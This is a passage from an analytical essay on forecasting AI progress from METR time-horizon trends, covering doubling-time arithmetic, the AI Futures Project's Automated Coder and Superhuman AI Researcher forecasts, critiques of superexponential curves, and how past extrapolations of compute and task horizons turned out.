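The target also includes a success rate. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at an 80% success rate was about a tenth of its horizon at 50%, so a forecaster who requires 80% has to add about 3.3 doublings. METR thinks some work where mistakes are costly and hard to detect would be worth automating only at a success rate above 98%.

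Because the formula takes a logarithm, a forecaster can be quite wrong about the target horizon and still get a useful date. Tripling the required horizon adds 1.6 doublings, which takes less than six months at the fast rate and 11 months at the slow one. But if no finite horizon would guarantee the milestone, the formula gives no date with a constant doubling time, and the forecast depends entirely on whether the doubling time shrinks.

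### The AI Futures Project's model

The best-known forecasts based on time horizons come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group, and Eli Lifland, a successful competitive forecaster, does much of the modelling. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the separate models used for the scenario with a single model that covers progress from today's AI to superintelligence.

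Its first main milestone is the Automated Coder. An AI reaches it when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecast has four steps:

1. Choose the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
2. Count the doublings needed to reach it, and decide how much easier or harder each one is than the last.
3. Convert those doublings into effective compute.
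4. Simulate the growth of effective compute from computing power, human researchers and AI assistance, and find the date when it reaches the required amount.

Growth in time horizons can therefore speed up in this model for two reasons. Each doubling may take less additional effective compute than the last, or effective compute may grow faster because AI helps with the research.

The parameter in the second step is called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". METR says that the model is highly sensitive to it and that there is little data to estimate it. According to METR, changing it alone can move the model's date for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

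The table shows how that can happen, using a simplified projection from Claude Opus 4.5, which had an 80% horizon of about 27 minutes when it came out in November 2025. The projection uses inputs from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one and the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

| Required 80% horizon | First doubling | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
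|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 5.5 months | March 2032 | May 2029 |
| One year | 5.5 months | June 2031 | March 2029 |
| Three years | 4 months | June 2030 | June 2028 |
| One year | 4 months | December 2029 | April 2028 |

Cutting the required horizon by two thirds makes the date only two to nine months earlier, while the shorter doubling time makes it 11 to 21 months earlier. The shape of the curve matters most, at least with the older inputs. With those, the first date in the table comes almost three years earlier if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and moves to 2038 if each takes 10% longer.

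Kokotajlo's actual median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The last column of the table happens to move by a similar amount, although it leaves out AI assistance and any slowdown in compute. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (AI Productivity, 2026) reports that Lifland, who now used a doubling time of 4.5 months, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030. The two forecasters used the same model and data, but their medians were two years apart.

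### titotal's critique

When a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, the starting horizon has surprisingly little effect on the forecast. In the earlier example, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. An AI that starts with a horizon of 40 hours reaches one year of work after 16 months. An AI that starts at one minute, a horizon 2,400 times shorter, takes 30 months, which is only 14 months longer. If every doubling took 3.6 months, the gap would be more than three years.

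This was one of the blogger titotal's main objections to the original *AI 2027* timelines model in a 2025 critique. The model gave substantial weight to a superexponential curve with the same 10% reduction. titotal argued that this made its forecasts depend far too little on what AI could currently do, and that there was little empirical support for choosing that curve.

Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and made corrections to the model. He still argued that superexponential growth was plausible, partly because an AI that can do everything a person can should have no maximum task length.

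The argument about unlimited horizons supports some upward bend, but it is no reason to prefer a 10% reduction to a 5% one, or to start the reduction today. A modeller could answer the complaint about the starting point by saying that an AI with a one-minute horizon would be earlier on the curve, where doublings take longer. That is reasonable, but the modeller would then have to estimate the position on the curve from past data, which fit several curves.

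### How the medians moved

In 2025 the group moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo had already moved his median for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model. The Japanese editor 一色 reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that its central dates were May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence.

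一色 attributes the delay to physical limits such as power shortages, slow data center construction and chip supply. The group itself attributes much of the delay to having become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Events in 2026 challenged that assumption most.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spring 2026 update | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
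| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The dates in the last row are earlier than those in the first two, even though SAR is a harder milestone.

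The range around a median date usually extends further on the late side. Suppose a forecaster expects 2.5 doublings a year, give or take one. The 5.6 doublings from 40 hours to a working year then take 27 months in the central case, 19 in the fast case and 45 in the slow one. The AI Futures Project gave another reason for the long tail in a reply to a reader. Growth in compute and the research workforce slows over time, so a forecast that moves later also tends to become less certain.

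The group also has a way of getting dates without a doubling time. *AI 2027* places the progression from full coding automation to superintelligence in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the same progression would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. For example, the 21 months from the scenario's release in April 2025 to the start of 2027 would become 21/0.65, or 32 months, ending in December 2027. By July 2026 the estimate was closer to 75%, which gives August 2027 to the end of 2028.

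This method assumes that events follow the scenario's trajectory at a different speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected later slowdowns in compute and workforce growth to delay the dates, and AI assistance to bring them forward.

### Moving away from time horizons

In August the group added two alternatives to the time-horizon method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the original method has "huge weaknesses". They don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which can lead to vastly different forecasts.

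Their favourite replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They estimate how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles and extrapolate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. They subtract one because an AI that doesn't help at all gives an uplift of 1. If uplift is 1.5 today and (uplift − 1) doubles every six months, then after 18 months (uplift − 1) will have grown from 0.5 to 4, and uplift will be 5.

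Projecting uplift uses the same formula with a different quantity. The target has a clearer meaning, since uplift directly measures how much AI helps, but the starting value is harder to measure because much of the evidence comes from people estimating their own productivity. The other alternative is to project revenue, which companies measure accurately but which is less closely related to what the group wants to forecast.

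Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They started from METR's judgment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace and that about 80% of this was due to AI. They concluded that AI alone had sped up progress by 1.7x, which matches 2^0.8. The *AI 2027* scenario reaches that speedup about five months later, in spring 2027. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the group's, had put the chance of reaching it by November at less than 4%.

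They then estimated the date of the SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
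| Tom Davidson's simple model, if AI can improve its own software without more compute | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing what to work on and which experiments to run. Most of the extrapolations in the table don't account for AI further speeding up its own development, but still give dates by mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development, and they give a 35–65% chance that an AI that could automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

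The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share much of their data. Two depend on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity, which METR considers very weak evidence. Others depend on METR's estimate of the speedup.

The February 2027 date is the least convincing. The group ran its model with many combinations of parameters and kept the runs that matched a 1.7x speedup. If only a few percent of the runs in Kokotajlo's version were that fast, the remaining runs share unusual parameters. They would give a good forecast if one of those combinations is right, but if something outside the model caused the speedup, they match November for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed and reached no strong conclusion.

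The filter also uses a single value for an uncertain number. METR's range for the total speedup is 1.3x to 3x, so the same 80% share would put AI's part anywhere from 1.2x to 2.4x. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later, because the runs that remained had slower growth.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks much of the November revision was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. If he is right, the revision was large partly because AI had changed and partly because the forecasters reacted late.

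### Which inputs move the date most

The ranking depends on the distance to the target. The table compares two projections that start from GPT-6 Astra's assumed 40 hours and use a doubling time of 3.6 months. The first target, one year of work on METR's tasks at 50% success, takes 5.6 doublings and is projected for May 2028. The second target, one year of real work at 80% success, adds a tenfold discount for real work and another tenfold discount for reliability, so it takes 12.3 doublings and is projected for May 2030.

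| Change | METR's tasks at 50% | Real work at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of seven months | 19 months later | 42 months later |
| Each doubling 10% longer than the last | 5 months later | 36 months later |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 4 months earlier | 18 months earlier |
| Target three times as long | 6 months later | 6 months later |
| Starting horizon half as long | 4 months later | 4 months later |
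| Starting horizon 20% shorter | 1 month later | 1 month later |

The doubling time is clearly the most important input for the nearer target, but the shape of the curve matters even more for the distant one. The distant date shifts by 54 months depending on whether each doubling takes 10% less time than the last or 10% more, compared with 42 months depending on whether the doubling time is 3.6 or seven months. This is why METR and the AI Futures Project both worry so much about the curve's shape, even though it has almost no effect on forecasts for the next year.

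The two tenfold discounts come next, at 12 months each. They would rank higher if AI improved more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. If some finite horizon is enough, the length of the target matters less than the amount of debate about it suggests.

Much of the technical work on METR's estimates changes the date only a little. METR's March correction to its curves delays a forecast by up to five weeks at the fast rate. The move from TH1 to TH1.1 had a larger effect, because it shortened METR's doubling time for models since 2024 by 20 days. That makes the date almost four months earlier over 5.6 doublings and eight months earlier over 12.3.

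## How past extrapolations have turned out

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute* for OpenAI. According to Kwa and colleagues, *AI and Compute* found that the compute, or amount of arithmetic, used in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, growing 11.5x a year.

Later studies found slower growth. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) estimated a doubling time of about six months since deep learning took off around 2010, and about ten months for the largest models since late 2015. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 4–5x a year, which is a doubling every 5.2 to 6 months. Over five years, that pace multiplies compute by 1,000 to 3,100, while the 2018 rate multiplies it by about 200,000, so a forecast using the 2018 rate would have been 65 to 200 times too high.

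The rapid growth in *AI and Compute* was probably due in part to a one-off jump. Around 2015, companies began to train a separate group of models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute. The paper covered growth of about 300,000x, which is 18.2 doublings in 62 months, or one every 3.4 months. Removing a jump of that size leaves 11.5 to 14.9 doublings, or one every 4.2 to 5.4 months.

Cost was the other problem. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, spending has to grow about 8x a year for compute to grow 11.5x a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run rises from $1 million to $36 billion in five years. A forecaster could have calculated this in 2018 without any new data.

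### METR's seven-month rate

METR's March 2025 rate, by contrast, proved too slow. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares four models from later that year with a seven-month doubling curve and finds that each reached its predicted task length one to three months early. The table repeats the comparison, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes on TH1, February 2025) with a doubling time of 207 days, and adds Claude Opus 4.5.

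| Model (2025) | Predicted | METR's TH1 estimate, with 95% interval | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April | 66 minutes | 94 (48–165) | 3.4 |
| Grok 4, July | 88 minutes | 109 (48–235) | 2.1 |
| GPT-5, August | 97 minutes | 138 (68–281) | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November | 137 minutes | 173 (81–411) | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November | 140 minutes | 289 (110–1,268) | 7.1 |

All five predictions are too low, but each is within METR's confidence interval. Because they share a starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon, they are weaker evidence against the seven-month rate than five independent misses would be. If that model's true horizon was 80 minutes, which is within its confidence interval, the first four models matched or fell short of their predictions and only Opus 4.5 exceeded its prediction. At the end of 2025, results on the original task suite gave no firm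 reason to abandon the seven-month rate.

The evidence became much stronger in 2026. The next table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute time horizon on TH1.1. It compares three doubling times that a forecaster could have taken from METR's work in spring 2025: the long-run figure, the 143 days that METR fitted to models from 2024, and four months, the middle of the three-to-five-month range that METR had suggested for the recent trend.

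| Model | 207 days | 143 days | Four months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3.9 hours | 7.2 hours | 10 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6.4 hours | 15 hours | 24 hours | about 40 hours |

The last measurement is the weakest, because it comes from TH2 rather than TH1.1 and is converted to hours from the working week that Faisal reports. Even without it, the long-run rate fails, because its prediction for Mythos Preview is less than half the low end of METR's interval. A doubling time of 166 days, the fastest in METR's range, predicts only 5.5 hours. Errors in the human times would not easily explain the gap, since ErnestScribbler calculates that they barely affect the doubling time unless they grow with task length.

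The four-month doubling time gave the closest predictions, though they were also too low each time. If Mythos Preview's horizon was exactly 16 hours, the actual doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 102 days. METR's interval corresponds to a range of 70 to 132 days.

The most recent rate is not always the right one to use. METR's suggestion of a speedup in 2024 turned out to be right, but it was based on only six models and could easily have been wrong. In 2018, the recent rate for training compute was based on six years of data, and it still turned out to be badly wrong.

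Forecasts of even faster growth also failed. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, or three doublings in under six months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. His forecast of how much AI would speed up research in 2026, however, was too low, judging by METR's assessment of Anthropic.

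The series also has few independent observations. Only four or five doublings separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the latest models, and the measurement for Astra includes all the growth already seen in Mythos Preview. METR doesn't test every important model. METR's list last summer had no estimates for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Models may therefore have reached a given horizon before METR measured it.

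The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes is a reason to take the speedup more seriously. Frontier models crossed it in 2023 and 2024, which should have made the older trend look faster than it was. The growth since February 2025 began at an hour, beyond the flat stretch, but was still faster than the older trend.

### What forecasters expected for 2026

By the end of January 2026, METR had published doubling times of 89 and 109 days for models since 2024. Forecasts for the rest of the year mostly stayed closer to the long-run rate.

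The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May. The panel expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in about eight months, an implied doubling time of about seven months. On 8 May METR put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, so one model delivered almost the whole of the expected growth while the survey was still going on. (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the horizon as four hours.)

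Much of that miss came from the starting point. Had the panel started from 3.1 hours in May and kept its seven-month doubling time, it would have expected 6.7 hours by December. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues later reported, it would have expected about 14 hours. We also can't tell from the panel's median how its members reasoned. Some may have extended METR's old trend, while others may have expected a fast start to the year and then a slowdown.

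Cotra started from a more current measurement, and her median forecast was 24 hours at 50% success. That implies a doubling time of 5.8 months, which is between METR's long-run and recent rates but much closer to the long-run rate. If Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, models passed her median at least four months early.

A forecast for a narrower skill became outdated even faster. *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 to study time horizons for models that must answer without a chain of thought. Its median forecast was that these horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran the same tasks on Astra and got a rough range of eight minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The UK AI Security Institute's separate estimate, on mathematics alone, was 30 minutes.

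Astra solves nearly all the tasks in that suite, so its exact horizon is uncertain, but even the low end of the range is above the value forecast for 2028. The forecast was out of date within months, even though it was based on more than seven years of data.

### AI 2027 and the Metaculus medians

The *AI 2027* scenario is easier to grade than most forecasts because it gave numbers and dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and by July 2026 their estimate had risen to about 75%. If both figures are averages since the scenario came out in April 2025, progress in the first half of 2026 was about 90% as fast as predicted, a larger increase than the averages show.

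A prediction's grade can depend heavily on when someone assigns it. In August 2025, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of the month. The best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared, or roughly half of the predicted gain. The scenario's superexponential curve also predicted an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and one commenter called this strong evidence against the curve because he couldn't see how a model with eight times that horizon would come out that year.

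At the end of 2025, progress was well behind the forecast. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 27 minutes, a ninth of what the curve required. By the following May, METR had measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, more than seven times GPT-5's. The curve had also risen by then, so progress was still behind the forecast, but by much less than it had seemed in December.

Other measures give different results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out that the scenario's chart has AI doing tasks of several months by now, far above a working week. However, Zvi reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario on how much AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo now says that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If he is right, the scenario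 will have got its most important date right after missing many of the intermediate ones, and a forecaster who graded it only on benchmarks would have discounted it too heavily.

Forecasts of AGI itself are harder to check, because none of the forecast dates has arrived. On Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast public questions, the median dates in late July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Both medians had moved to later dates since early 2025, while time horizons were growing faster than METR's original trend. Over a longer period they had moved to much earlier dates, from about 50 years away to five, according to Sarma and colleagues.

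A median forecast can move later even when nobody changes their mind about the pace of progress. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive between 2026 and 2035 and considers every year equally likely. The median is the end of 2030. If two years pass without AGI, the remaining eight years are still equally likely, and the median moves to the end of 2031. The definitions matter too, because some of the Metaculus criteria involve robotics, which METR's tasks don't cover.

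Changes in such medians are therefore poor evidence about growth rates. Surveys have the same weakness. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording the same definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

### Using several rates at once

A forecaster can combine the long-run rate and the recent one, most simply by taking a weighted average. The average should use doublings per year rather than doubling times. METR's doubling times of 196 and 89 days correspond to 1.9 and 4.1 doublings a year. With equal weights, the average is 3.0 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 122 days. Averaging the doubling times directly gives 143 days, which puts too much weight on the slower rate.

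The right weight depends on how noisy the recent rate is and how far the true rate may have moved. If the long-run rate's own sampling error is small enough to ignore, the weight that minimizes the expected squared error is

weight on the recent rate = B² / (B² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the recent rate and B is the typical distance between the long-run rate and the true current one, both in doublings per year. For six models over 18 months, σ is about 0.48 if each model typically falls half a doubling above or below the trend. A forecaster who thinks the rate rarely moves by more than 0.2 doublings a year should give the recent rate about 15% of the weight. That share rises to 52% if B is 0.5 and 81% if B is 1.

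B is a judgment about causes, which people disagree about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* summarises work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Someone who agrees and expects spending growth to slow would give the recent rate less weight for the years after the slowdown.

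The two histories in this section allow a small test of equal weights. For compute, the long-run rate is the two-year doubling time that OpenAI found for the decades before 2012. For time horizons, all three projected rates were available in spring 2025.

| Doubling time | Training compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate | 24 months | 6.8 months |
| Recent rate | 3.4 months | 4.7 months |
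| Equal weights | 6 months | 5.6 months |
| What later data showed | 5.2–6 months | about 3.3 months |

The average was almost exactly right for compute and too slow for time horizons. It can never be the worst of the three projections, which helps someone who doesn't know which rate will hold. But when the true rate is outside the range between the other two, as it was for time horizons, any average does worse than the nearer one.

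A forecaster can also give each doubling time a probability, such as 40% for 3.6 months and 30% each for 4.3 and seven months. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, the horizon would reach a working year in May 2028, September 2028 and December 2029 respectively. That gives a 70% chance of reaching it by the end of 2028, with a median of September 2028. This is more useful than a single date because it shows how much of the probability depends on the fast rates.

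Averaging the projected horizons would be misleading. Over three years, time horizons grow about 1,000x at the fastest of these rates and 35x at the slowest. If the two are equally likely, the average is over 500x, which matches neither rate and depends almost entirely on the faster one. Medians and ranges avoid this problem.

Probabilities also give new data a definite role. If a model typically misses the trend by σ doublings, a new measurement multiplies the odds of the fast rate against the slow one by

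e^((slow rate's miss² − fast rate's miss²) / (2σ²))

A forecaster in February 2025 might have given equal odds to doubling times of four months and 207 days, with a standard deviation of one doubling for measurement error. Opus 4.5 was 1.1 doublings above the slow prediction and 0.2 above the fast one, which would raise the probability of the fast rate from 50% to 64%. Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 16 hours, was 2.0 doublings from the slow prediction and 0.7 from the fast one, which alone would raise the probability from 50% to 86%. Treating the two results as independent would overstate the evidence, because they share a starting point and many of the same tasks.

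That forecaster would have moved steadily towards the faster rate without having to declare that the old trend had ended. But the method only compares the rates on the list, so if none of them is right, the forecaster will still become confident in the least bad one.

Forecasters should set their rule in advance, whichever method they use. The rule has to specify the task suite, the success level, the fitting window, the weights, and what happens when the suite changes. It can also include triggers for starting the forecast again. Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers set such triggers, and suggest AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

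No one appears to have published a test of these methods on AI data. The closest is Epoch AI's test of how well eight curves predict later models, which didn't cover weights, probabilities over several rates, or fixed windows. An analyst could test the methods directly on METR's public data by applying every rule to the models available at each past date, forecasting a year ahead, and recording the errors in doublings. But METR's series has only three models from before GPT-4, so the test could hardly begin before March 2023. That leaves three one-year forecasts that don't overlap, which is enough to expose a terrible rule but too few to choose between reasonable ones.
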